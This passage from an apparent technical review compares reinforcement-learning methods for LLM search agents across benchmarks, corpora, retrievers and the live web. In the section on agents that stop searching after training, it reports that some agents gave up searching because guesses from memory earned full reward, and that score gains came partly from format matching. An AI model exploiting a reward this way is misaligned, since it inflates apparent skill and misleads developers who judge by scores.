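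Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and trained Qwen3-8B with all four methods on both versions of the corpus. They also tested each agent on both versions, using 4,125 questions. The scores are exact-match percentages over all the questions.

| Corpus for training / testing | Answer reward only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed / completed | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |
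| Original / completed | 43.69 | 44.11 | 43.70 | 42.57 |
| Completed / original | 39.89 | 37.76 | 40.54 | 35.60 |
| Original / original | 36.15 | 36.86 | 36.44 | 35.76 |

When tested with the completed corpus, agents that had also trained on it scored 2.1 to 5.8 points higher than agents trained on the original. Completing the corpus for both training and testing raised scores by 8.9 to 13.3 points, far more than any change of algorithm did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the training algorithm. This is only partly true of the training corpus alone, because the best and worst algorithms were 4.9 points apart on the completed corpus, and only two of the four methods gained more than that from training on it.

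Using the original corpus also obscured the differences between algorithms. When the four agents were trained and tested on it, they scored within 1.1 points of each other, and the answer-only agent came third. That agent came first on the completed corpus, so a ranking from the original corpus may be a poor guide to which algorithm is better.

To check that the missing documents were responsible, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 affected questions and trained on the remaining 5,679. If the two corpora differed in some other important way, a large gap should have remained, but it shrank to between 0.2 and 1.0 points when they tested every agent on the completed corpus. Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about which corpus gave better results for three of the four methods, but the gap is small either way.

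In the same control, removing the affected questions, which made up more than a third of the training set, improved every method trained on the original corpus by between 1.7 and 4.2 points, whichever table is used. For the answer-only agent, removing the questions raised the score from 43.69 to about 46, and keeping them but supplying their evidence raised it to 49.49. Training on the affected questions therefore accounts for a little under half of the points that agent lost, and having fewer good questions to learn from accounts for the rest.

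A better training corpus improved accuracy mostly on the datasets used in training. Zhao and colleagues took their training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, so PopQA and Bamboogle were unseen. For the answer-only agent, training on the completed corpus added 9.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 0.2 on PopQA. Across the four methods, the changes on PopQA ranged from −2.6 to +2.6 and averaged almost zero. Bamboogle scores rose by 1.8 to 4.2 points, or at most about five questions. PopQA needs only one document per question, so it may be a poor test of the skills gained from better multi-hop training.

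The test corpus limits scores even for a well-trained agent. When the best answer-only agent searched the original corpus instead of the completed one, its score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, while its score on Bamboogle hardly changed. This may help explain why RAG did worse than direct inference on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the 2025 results (0.160 against 0.253 with the 14B model). A search that can't find the evidence returns only distracting passages, and a trained agent may have learned to rely on them less.

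### Results from late 2026

By late 2026, agents of the same size had improved on the original Search-R1 by about 5 to 8 points, depending on the starting point. Among recent results with Qwen2.5-7B, *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest average on the seven sets. Its method, ISA-Distill, adds a teacher to reinforcement learning. The teacher is a frozen copy of the agent that receives extra information during training and scores the agent's own actions.

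A teacher that already has a fact may undervalue a search for it. In a test on 396 searches that had helped a 3B agent reach the right answer, giving the teacher the relevant fact lowered its score for the search in 63.4% of cases. ISA-Distill therefore has the agent answer a short question about the fact 32 times without searching, and uses the agent's confidence to estimate whether it can recall the fact. The teacher's feedback then favours looking for evidence if the agent probably can't recall the fact, and using the fact if it probably can.

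The table compares recent systems with the original ones. All scores are exact-match percentages, and each question set counts equally.

| System | Model | Two training sets | Five unseen sets | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, PPO (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B base | 45.7 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
| Search-R1, GRPO (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.8 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| SARL (October 2026) | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 44.5 | 45.4 |
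| SOAR (October 2026) | Qwen2.5-7B base | 45.2 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| ISA-Distill (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | **48.7** | **47.7** | **48.0** |

ISA-Distill scored 7.9 points higher than the GRPO version of Search-R1 on the training sets and 8.6 points higher on the unseen ones, so this gain also carries over to new question sets. Its lead over the stronger PPO version, trained from the base model, is 4.9 points. The baseline figures in Sun and colleagues' table are identical to the scores Jin and colleagues published in 2025. ISA-Distill uses annotated evidence during training, whereas Search-R1 needs only the reference answers.

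SOAR (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates what the model recalls from what it retrieves and has the model state which source it used. It scored 44.8%, 3.3 points more than the 41.5% Huang and colleagues obtained when they reran Search-R1 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model. The gain was 1.6 points on the training datasets and 3.9 on the unseen ones. For naive RAG, however, they reused the 2025 scores, so the comparison reflects a year and a half of improvements to the agents but none to the RAG pipeline.

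Small models have made the clearest progress. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ISA-Distill averaged 43.9%, slightly above the 7B version of Search-R1 from 2025. It scored 20.5% on MuSiQue and 40.0% on Bamboogle, where the original 3B base model had barely beaten RAG. Training, rather than model size, therefore caused the early failure on those sets.

Parameter count alone doesn't determine the ranking. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports an average of 46.3% for Search-R1's recipe with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. ISA-Distill scores higher with a 7B model, but the training algorithms also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

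Small leads in these averages mean little because Bamboogle's 125 questions count as much as the thousands in each of the other sets. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the closest competitor to ISA-Distill was SD-Search, which averaged 47.6%, 0.4 points behind ISA-Distill. Sampling error on Bamboogle alone can move a seven-set average by more than that. GiGPO's average of 47.2% in the same comparison depended on an unusually high 68.9% on Bamboogle. Without Bamboogle, GiGPO would average 43.6% and ISA-Distill 47.6%.

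The method of averaging can change a score by more than a new algorithm does. *SkillForge* (2026) reports an average of 48.7% over all 51,713 test questions pooled together, so larger datasets count for more and Bamboogle hardly counts. The Search-R1 scores in its table average 42.9% by this method and 38.4% if each dataset counts equally. The 48.7% is therefore not comparable with ISA-Distill's 48.0% and may not be a new record.

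Lee and colleagues also tested their agents on harder questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents, and from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. SARL's exact match was 16.1% on FRAMES and 4.9% on GAIA, compared with 10.0% and 3.2% for their run of Search-R1. SARL made a large relative gain on FRAMES but still got most questions wrong on both datasets. The agents could search only the 2018 Wikipedia, which may lack much of the information these questions require.

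### Recall from memory

The questions in all seven datasets are about facts on Wikipedia, which language models are usually trained on. In their November 2026 survey, Tang and colleagues argue that part of every score on such tests measures what the model remembers from training, because the corpus is a public copy of Wikipedia older than the models that search it. They add that the evidence for each question is usually a sentence or two. An agent can therefore do well by combining a few well-known facts, whereas the main purpose of RAG is to supply knowledge the model lacks.

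The R1 baseline, trained without a search engine, gives a rough idea of how much memory could contribute to Search-R1's scores. With the 7B base model, the baseline scored 0.276, which is 64% of Search-R1's 0.431. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.539, compared with 0.638 for Search-R1. With the 14B base model, the TriviaQA scores were 0.626 without search and 0.676 with it, and on Bamboogle the search engine added only five correct answers. These figures show how well a model can score on these tests without searching, but not whether Search-R1 answered from memory, since it may have found the same facts by searching.

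PopQA asks about obscure subjects, so models can answer fewer of its questions from memory. The 7B base model scored 0.202 on it without search, and Search-R1 scored 0.457. This 25.5-point gap is the largest across the seven datasets, compared with 9.9 points on TriviaQA. Search training therefore helps most clearly when the model can answer little from memory, though RAG already scored 0.392 on PopQA with a single search.

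Both pipelines and agents can draw on what is stored in their weights, so memory doesn't automatically favour agents. But reinforcement learning may improve recall as well as search, as it did for R1, and the final score combines the two. Overlap between test questions and training data can have the same effect. Tang and colleagues point to an analysis of RETRO, an earlier retrieval model, in which filtering out overlapping text changed how the scores should be interpreted.

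Tang and colleagues recommend separating the explanations by comparing a model's answers without documents, with retrieved documents and with the correct evidence supplied. A model given the correct evidence may still answer from memory, so they also describe tests that remove the evidence or replace it with contradictory evidence. A researcher can credit retrieval for an answer only after showing that the model couldn't answer without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer. The averages reported for the seven sets aren't enough to show either. A better benchmark would use private or regularly updated documents and questions that need more than one search, but the existing collections of this kind are small.

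## Transfer to other search engines, document collections and the live web

The main tests of Search-R1 changed the questions but kept the retriever and the corpus from training. An agent in practical use may face four further changes, and researchers use "generalisation" for all of them:

- A new retriever ranks the same documents differently. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained agents with one search engine and tested them with others.
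- A new corpus contains different documents. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, trained agents on invented encyclopaedia pages and tested them on Wikipedia.
- A new subject area has its own vocabulary and kinds of evidence. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, tested whether practice on scientific papers and financial filings also improves research on other topics.
- The open web replaces a fixed corpus with pages that change and vary in quality. Song and colleagues tested R1-Searcher on the web after training it locally, while Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, used the live web for training too.

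Moving to the web changes the retriever and the corpus at the same time, so a web score alone can't separate their effects.

### Training with one search engine and testing with another

In May 2025, Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model separately with each of four search engines, all using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One engine returned random passages, one used BM25, and two used the dense retriever E5, one with exact search and the other with approximate search. Exact search compares the query with every passage, while approximate search is faster but misses some of the best matches. The table gives each agent's average over the usual seven question sets when tested with the engine used in its training.

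| Search engine | Recall | Exact match | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Avoid searching |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Search more and more often |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | Search in moderation |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | Search in moderation |

A search that returns random text uses up one of the agent's few actions without improving its answer, so training favours answering from memory. With BM25, more searches helped because the agent often needed several differently worded queries to find the evidence. BM25 was the weaker engine on some question sets, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it had higher recall than either version of E5, and the agent using it scored 0.370, compared with 0.287 for the agent using approximate E5.

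These scores depend on both what each agent learned and how good its search engine was during the test. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues swapped the engines at test time and added Google. They used 512 questions from Bamboogle, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Each cell below is the simple average of the scores on these three datasets.

| Trained with | Tested with BM25 | E5, approximate | E5, exact | Google |
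|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.335 | 0.450 |
| E5, approximate | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.322 | 0.488 |
| E5, exact | 0.291 | 0.298 | 0.326 | 0.485 |

The choice of training engine changed the average score on any given test engine by only 1 to 4 points. Switching an agent from BM25 to Google raised its average by 18 to 22 points. The agents therefore coped well with a new engine and benefited from a better one they had never used. Google's advantage was largest on SimpleQA, where the agents averaged 0.582 with Google and 0.259 with exact E5. Some of that gain must come from the larger corpus, since Google searches the web and E5 searched only Wikipedia.

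The swap test did not include the agent trained on random passages, so it is unclear whether an agent that has learned not to search would resume searching when given a useful engine.

### From invented documents to Wikipedia

SearchGym changes the corpus more drastically, replacing it with a fictional one. Zhang and colleagues generated a network of about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations, then had a language model write a Wikipedia-style page for each. They produced about 41,000 questions by following chains of 1 to 12 links through the network. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have memorised them before training.

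The agents then searched the real 2018 Wikipedia. The Qwen2.5-7B base model trained in SearchGym averaged 58.6% across the seven question sets, with another language model judging the answers. Search-R1 averaged 52.6%. ASearcher, an agent from 2025, averaged 56.6% when trained with local search and 54.6% when trained on the live web. Training on invented pages therefore prepared the base model well for searching real ones. The same training worked less well for the instruct version, which averaged only 46.5%.

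The Qwen2.5-7B base agent also beat a one-search RAG pipeline on single-hop questions, averaging 56.6% on the three sets compared with 37.5% for RAG. With the newer Qwen3 models, however, all the improvement over RAG came from multi-hop questions. The Qwen3-8B agent averaged 61.3% on the four multi-hop sets, compared with 30.8% for RAG, but on the three single-hop sets it averaged 56.6% and RAG averaged 56.9%. The RAG model had no search training, so a capable recent model may gain nothing from an agent's extra searches when one document is enough.

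### R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher on the open web

Song and colleagues trained R1-Searcher with a local copy of Wikipedia from 2019, then let it use Google for the 125 Bamboogle questions. It answered 62.4% correctly with Google and 52.8% with the local copy. Search-o1, a prompted loop that also searched online and used a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 56.0%. The paper reports R1-Searcher's leads as relative differences of 18.2% and 11.4%, which are 9.6 and 6.4 percentage points, or 12 and 8 questions.

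Because the web pages were so long, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarise them before R1-Searcher read them. The test shows that an agent trained with local search can write useful Google queries and combine the results, but it doesn't show that the agent can find the relevant passage in a raw web page.

DeepResearcher, from April 2025, used live web searches during training. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 80,000 questions from NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, allowing up to 10 tool calls per attempt. They removed any question the untrained model answered correctly without searching in at least one of 10 attempts. The agent chose which search results to open, and a separate agent read each page in segments and extracted the relevant parts.

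Zheng and colleagues report gains of up to 28.9 points over prompted agents and up to 7.2 points over agents trained on a local corpus. The table gives the scores behind these figures, measured as the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. The "best untrained system" is chosen from prompted loops and a one-search RAG pipeline.

| Question set | Used to train DeepResearcher | Best untrained system | Best locally trained agent | DeepResearcher |
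|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | yes | 59.6 | 60.0 | **61.9** |
| TriviaQA | yes | 75.8 | 79.1 | **85.0** |
| HotpotQA | yes | 43.8 | 63.0 | **64.3** |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | yes | 37.7 | 65.8 | **66.6** |
| MuSiQue | no | 21.3 | 28.3 | **29.3** |
| Bamboogle | no | 53.6 | 65.6 | **72.8** |
| PopQA | no | 48.8 | 47.0 | **52.7** |

DeepResearcher beat Search-o1 with web access by 28.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the datasets it was trained on. On NQ and PopQA, it led the one-search pipeline by less than 4 points. It beat R1-Searcher by 7.2 points on Bamboogle, a difference of nine questions. On four of the other sets, it led the best locally trained agent by less than 2 points, which could be chance with only 512 questions per set. Search-R1 had a higher token F1 than DeepResearcher on NQ and HotpotQA.

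Zheng and colleagues' comparison of DeepResearcher with R1-Searcher can't establish their conclusion that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement for developing robust research capabilities". R1-Searcher had trained on about a tenth as many questions, and in this test it could search only English Wikipedia, through Bing, while DeepResearcher could open any site. The evidence for Bamboogle's questions is on Wikipedia, although Zheng and colleagues attribute the result on that benchmark to questions that go beyond Wikipedia. A fair test would train the same model on the same questions and change only the search environment.

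Training on the live web was also hard to run. Each training step involved 4,096 attempts, and the researchers needed 50 servers to handle the searches and page requests. Some websites blocked the crawler or returned irrelevant text, and the search services limited the number of requests per second. To save money, the researchers reused the results of identical queries for about a week.

### Whether training needs the live web

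*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) comes close to a fair comparison of training with local and live search. It describes an agent that can also handle images, trained once with a local Wikipedia corpus and once with live Google results, under otherwise identical settings. The agent trained with live results scored only 1.88 points higher on average across five benchmarks, while local training was 13.1 times faster.

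SearchGym's agent did better on the live web than a web-trained agent. The table compares agents built on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, using GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, two tests of open-ended research. A question counts as solved if any of four attempts is correct.

| Agent | Search during training | GAIA | xbench | Search fees for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | local | 26.2% | 43.0% | none |
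| ASearcher | live web | 38.8% | 32.0% | over $500 |
| SearchGym | simulated | **42.7%** | **49.0%** | none |

SearchGym leads web-trained ASearcher by only four questions out of 103 on GAIA, but by 17 points on xbench. The two also differ in their training questions, so the search environment may not be the cause. Comparing the two versions of ASearcher is also inconclusive, because the one trained on the live web did much better on GAIA and much worse on xbench.

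The strongest evidence on transfer comes from DR Tulu 2, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in December 2026. Chen and colleagues built its training environments with a tool called DR-Anything, which starts from a document collection and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a way to check the answer. DR-Anything also predicts which queries the agent being trained is likely to issue, fetches matching web pages once, and adds them to the local collection. The agent being trained searches only this collection.

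Chen and colleagues compared simulated with live training in general web search, finance and science. They tested every agent on the live web.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on the live web | Search fees | Average wait for searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Simulation | **38.2%** | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

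Simulated training worked at least as well as live training, at about 1/260 of the search fees, which don't include the cost of the computers that trained the model. The savings matter because, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, one attempt at a deep research task often takes more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate about 10 million queries.

### What made the simulations good enough

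Chen and colleagues note that in earlier work, agents trained on ready-made local collections, such as Wikipedia, often did worse than agents trained with live search. The newer simulations differ from those collections in several ways that plausibly explain the better results.

To make sure that the evidence could be found, Zhang and colleagues generated 15 search queries for every link in their fictional network and kept the link only if at least five of them retrieved the right page. This avoids the problem that Zhao and colleagues found with the 2018 version of Wikipedia, where training rewarded lucky guesses because documents were missing.

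Pages other than those containing the evidence also affect how well an agent trains. With the same training questions, Chen and colleagues got better results from a corpus expanded with pages retrieved with DR-Anything's predicted queries than from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. An agent searching the expanded corpus can follow a wrong lead and still get realistic search results. DR-Anything still depends on the real web for its pages, but it fetches them in advance.

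In SearchGym, agents must also decide what to read. A search returns only short snippets with addresses, and the agent must open pages in a separate step. When Zhang and colleagues removed that step and returned whole documents, accuracy on GAIA fell from 42.7% to 35.9%. Removing the second stage of training, which contained the more complex questions, lowered it further, to 28.2%.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows that the amount of detail in search snippets can shape an agent's habits. Its simulated search engine was designed to leave details out of the snippets. Agents trained with it increased the pages they opened per attempt from about 2.5 to about 4, while agents trained with a live engine, whose snippets often contained enough information, dropped to about 1.5. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many pieces of information, the simulation-trained agent reached an item-level F1 of 50.3%,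 compared with 45.6% for the live-trained one.

The best retriever for training may not be the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues found that an agent trained with a weaker retriever learned to search more persistently and then did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger dense retriever. In Jin and colleagues' swap test, by contrast, the agent trained with BM25 did slightly worse on Google than the two trained with E5. The search budget may explain the difference. Search-R1's standard setup allows only four actions, so persistence can't help much, whereas DR Tulu 2 was trained with up to 150 tool calls per attempt. In both cases the weak retriever still found useful evidence some of the time, unlike the random retriever, with which agents learned to stop searching.

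### Training in a subject area and transfer to it

An agent can do well in a specialist field because it was trained in that field or because its general search skills carry over. Most specialist results come from agents trained in the field. Kalyan and Andrews, in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to search legal documents, and it scored 85% on a legal search benchmark, compared with 78% for frontier models of 2025. This shows that training in a field can make up for a large difference in general ability, but it is no evidence that an agent trained on Wikipedia could search legal documents equally well.

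*PaperSearchQA* also trains agents in a specific field, using questions written from biomedical abstracts. The agents did better than retrieval methods without reinforcement learning, but the test used the same kind of questions and the same collection of abstracts as the training.

DR Tulu 2 provides some evidence of transfer. As Chen and colleagues added training in science and finance, the agent's average score kept rising, including on benchmarks outside the fields it had trained in. Ai2 also reports that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task. Because training in a new field can take so few questions, developers may not need to rely on transfer.

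In Jin and colleagues' engine swaps, however, better search results hardly helped with graduate-level science. The agents, which had trained on everyday factual questions, averaged between 0.293 and 0.313 on GPQA's science questions with every engine, including Google. GPQA normally offers four options per question, so guessing would score 0.25.

### Hard browsing tests and frontier systems

BrowseComp is a benchmark of short questions whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. Agents trained on easier questions improve little on such questions. *CAFE* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed corpus, for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The untrained model scored 4.4% exact match, and the best trained version scored 7.7%.

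Newer agents built for long searches do far better on the original, live version. DR Tulu 2 scored 44.6% with 4 billion parameters, so model size alone does not explain the low scores in *CAFE*. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 64.1% for an agent that can also operate a browser, and 75.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, which tests searching the Chinese web. Averaged over ten research benchmarks, DR Tulu 2 scored 49.3%, within a point of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times its size.

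BrowseComp scores are difficult to compare across developers because their agents use different tools and different ways of shortening a long search history to fit the model's context. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) therefore ran 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same tools and without shortening their search histories, which may have lowered their scores. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) adds that live search results change over time and that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers and logs. A model may have seen an answer in training or may find it online without doing the intended research.

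Developers of closed systems disclose little about how they train models to search. Zheng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI acknowledged using reinforcement learning for Deep Research but hadn't published its methods in detail. *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that frontier models should train without internet access, and that the company has built an offline substitute for the web. OpenAI gave safety as its reason, so the decision doesn't show that offline training produces searchers as good as those trained on the live web.

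## Refining queries and deciding when to stop

On every turn, a search agent decides whether it has enough information to answer and, if not, what to search for. Training can raise its score by improving either decision, or by improving how it reads passages or words its answers. Experiments from 2026 that separate these skills suggest that better queries account for little of the gain.

### How one result supplies the next query

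When the agent is asked where the author of *The Dispossessed* took a first degree, it gets the name for its next query from the passage on the novel. Repeating the original question would return much the same passages, so the agent has to replace "the author of *The Dispossessed*" with "Ursula K. Le Guin" and search for her education. Once it has her biography, it has evidence for both parts of the question and can stop.

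*CO-GRAFT* includes a real chain of this kind. The question is what Toronto Pearson International Airport's namesake organised to win the Nobel Peace Prize. Before search training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model wrote that the airport was named after Samuel Leonard Tilley, searched for Tilley and the prize, and answered "Sir William Randal Cremer". The trained version searched for the airport first and identified Lester B. Pearson. It then made three searches about Pearson, including one on the Suez crisis, and correctly answered "the United Nations Emergency Force". The base model's query was reasonable for Tilley, but the model had filled in the bridge entity from memory and got it wrong.

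Sometimes the agent already has the right name but needs to reword its query. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about when the man who was president of Notre Dame in 2012 took office. Untrained Qwen3-8B searched once, found that John I. Jenkins was chosen as president-elect in April 2004, and answered 2004, although the evidence didn't include the date he took office. After training, it sent two differently worded queries at once, and one of the extra passages gave 2005 as the start of his term.

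### Two models share one rollout

To find out which of these skills training improved, *CO-GRAFT*, from November 2026, has a trained agent and its untrained original write a single rollout together. It divides everything they write into four roles:

- **Reasoning** is the text before each action.
- **Decision** is the choice between searching and answering.
- **Query** is the text sent to the search engine.
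- **Answer** is the wording of the final answer.

Each model controls some of the roles. For example, if the trained agent controls reasoning and answers, it might write that the next step is to find out where Le Guin studied. The untrained model then decides to search and writes the query, and the trained agent reads the passages and continues reasoning. Both models see all the text so far, and the search engine runs live, so a different query can change every later step.

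Either the untrained model or the trained agent can control each of the four roles, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers ran all 16 on the same 1,000 questions from NQ and 1,000 from HotpotQA. To check that their software didn't distort the results, they compared it with the original Search-R1 code when one model controlled every role. The scores were within about one point of each other in 28 of 32 comparisons and differed by at most 2.3 points in the other four.

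They needed all the combinations because the value of a role depends on which model controls the others. A better query helps little if the model that reads the results misses the answer. Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain, account for this. The invented example below has only two roles.

| Roles the trained agent controls | Exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Query | 24 |
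| Answer | 30 |
| Query and answer | 40 |

If the trained agent takes over the query first, the score rises by 4 points, and taking over the answer then adds 16. In the opposite order, each adds 10. A role's Shapley value is its average gain over the two orders, which is (4 + 10)/2 = 7 for the query and (16 + 10)/2 = 13 for the answer. The two values sum to the total gain of 20.

Some of the gain may appear only when the trained agent controls both roles. Here that part is 6 points (40 − 24 − 30 + 20), which the Shapley values split equally between the roles. *CO-GRAFT* also reports these joint effects separately, as Möbius terms.

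Four roles can change hands in 24 orders, and the average over all of them is

φ_i = sum over S of [|S|! (3 − |S|)! / 4!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here *S* is any set of roles that excludes *i*, |S| is the number of roles in *S*, and v(S) is the score when the trained agent controls exactly those roles.

### Which skills improved

The next table gives the NQ results for eight agents trained with GRPO. The last four columns give each role's percentage of the gain. The researchers didn't divide gains under four points, because small differences would make the percentages unreliable.

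| Model | Exact match | Searches per question | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 15.8 to 45.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 70 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 21.8 to 41.3 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 36 | 21 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 25.5 to 48.2 | 1.4 to 1.1 | 40 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 30.9 to 41.9 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 34 | 6 | 14 | 46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 2.1 to 17.2 | 0.2 to 0.0 | 27 | 26 | 0 | 47 |
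| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 12.7 to 28.8 | 0.8 to 0.8 | −23 | 41 | 16 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 12.6 to 44.2 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 33 | 18 | 15 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 29.0 to 32.2 | 1.4 to 0.0 | – | – | – | – |

Query writing accounted for the smallest or second-smallest share of the gain for every model in the table with a large enough gain. According to the paper's abstract, this share never exceeds 15%, but the paper's tables show 16% in three cases: Llama-3.2-1B instruct on NQ and on HotpotQA, and a PPO-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B base on HotpotQA. The error is too small to affect the conclusion. Query writing contributed at most 4.8 points, out of the 31.6 that Llama-3.2-3B base gained on NQ.

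A control experiment supports this result. Untrained Qwen2.5 models scored at most 3 points higher when given the passages that the PPO-trained agents had retrieved. Letting the trained agent write the reasoning added 11 to 22 points, whether the passages were fixed or came from live searches. Search is still necessary, but these untrained models could already write usable queries, and training mostly improved how they used the results.

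Part of the improvement was only in format. Qwen2.5-3B base gave a properly marked answer to 53% of the NQ questions before training and 98% afterwards. When looser scoring accepted extra words around the right answer, the answer role's share of the Qwen2.5-7B base model's gain on NQ fell from 38% to −5%. The gain credited to answers in the Qwen2.5 models therefore came largely from matching the required format. In Llama-3.2-1B instruct, most of that gain remained under the looser scoring, so its answers had also become more accurate.

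The reasoning share is harder to interpret because it combines planning, reading the passages and following the format. It was higher on HotpotQA than on NQ for six of the seven models with a large enough gain, as one would expect for questions that connect two facts. But some of the 70% for Qwen2.5-3B base may reflect learning to complete a turn properly.

In some models, the trained agent's reasoning and its decisions to search or answer improved results only in combination. Giving the trained Llama-3.2-3B base agent control of reasoning alone raised the NQ score by 0.1 points, and giving it control of the decision alone lowered the score by 2.5. Giving it control of both added 8.8 points beyond the sum of those effects. A plan to search for Le Guin's education doesn't help if the other model then decides to answer instead of searching.

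All of these agents had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and none received a reward for individual queries. The small query share therefore applies to agents trained mainly on their final answers. Other rewards might teach agents to write better queries.

### A fixed number of searches does as well

*CO-GRAFT* tested whether agents learn when to stop by replacing the trained agent's stopping decisions with a fixed number of searches, from zero to four, while the agent still did everything else. In every case tested, the best fixed number scored within one exact-match point of the full agent. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO, the best number was one on NQ and two on HotpotQA. The full agent made about two searches per question on both datasets, so a fixed rule would have cut its searches on NQ by about half with almost no effect on accuracy.

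This suggests that the agents learned roughly how many searches a type of question needs, but not how to judge whether they had found enough for a particular question. The evidence is limited to two Qwen2.5 agents, and the researchers chose the best fixed number using the test questions, which favours the fixed rule. Applying the rule also requires knowing which question set a question comes from, but a deployed system would receive one-search and two-search questions together. The agents can tell them apart to some extent, since the GRPO version of Qwen2.5-3B base averaged 1.1 searches on NQ and 1.6 on HotpotQA.

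The right number of searches also depends on the model. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) told untrained Qwen2.5 models to make a fixed number of searches. The 14B model nearly reached its best accuracy on NQ with one search, but on Bamboogle its accuracy peaked at three and then declined. The 7B model peaked at two on Bamboogle, while the 3B model was still improving at the largest number tested. Bamboogle is so small that the exact peaks are uncertain, but extra searches don't always help.

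PPO training can also push an agent to search as often as possible. On NQ, the PPO version of the Qwen2.5-7B base model used all four searches on almost every question and gained 20.8 points, while the GRPO version averaged 1.1 searches and gained 22.7.

### Agents that stop searching after training

Training can also stop a model from searching. Llama-3.2-3B instruct averaged 1.4 searches per question on NQ before training and none afterwards, and its score rose by only 3.2 points. On HotpotQA, it went from 1.6 searches to none and gained 1.3 points. The base version kept searching about once per question. On NQ, it started 16 points behind the instruct version and finished 12 points ahead.

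An agent's score can rise even when it stops searching. Llama-3.2-1B base also stopped searching, yet its exact-match score on NQ rose from 2.1 to 17.2. The share of questions it answered in the proper format rose from 40% to 100%, which probably explains much of the gain. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the agent was learning to search. Tracking the average number of searches would show that it had stopped.

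*CO-GRAFT* doesn't establish why these Llama models stopped searching. Llama-3.2-1B base made only 0.2 searches per question at the start, so training had few successful searches to reinforce. That can't explain the 3B instruct model, which had searched regularly. Since a correct guess from memory also earns full reward, a model that often succeeds without searching can gradually stop searching. Song and colleagues had the same problem with a Llama model.

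An agent can also learn to search only once. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the Qwen2.5-7B base model trained with IGPO, which rewards each search for making the correct answer more likely, averaged 1.00 searches per question. It had the best score of the four methods on PopQA, where one document is enough, but scored only 34.95% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, against 63.42% for the agent rewarded only for its answers.

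### Whether trained agents write better queries

Zhao and colleagues tested queries more directly in May 2026. They gave four trained Qwen3-8B agents 2,000 questions for which annotators had marked the supporting documents. At every search, they also showed the untrained Qwen3-8B the same question and search history, told it to write the next query, and compared the results of the two models' queries.

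They measured each query's recall of the supporting documents and its overlap, which is the share of its results that earlier searches had already returned. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of searches.

| Measure | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 63.98 | 63.50 | **66.08** | 59.50 |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
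| Recall, trained agent | 37.23 | **49.58** | 43.09 | 39.76 |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.73 | 40.00 | 43.62 | 42.55 |
| Overlap, trained agent | **4.20** | 10.48 | 40.15 | 26.51 |
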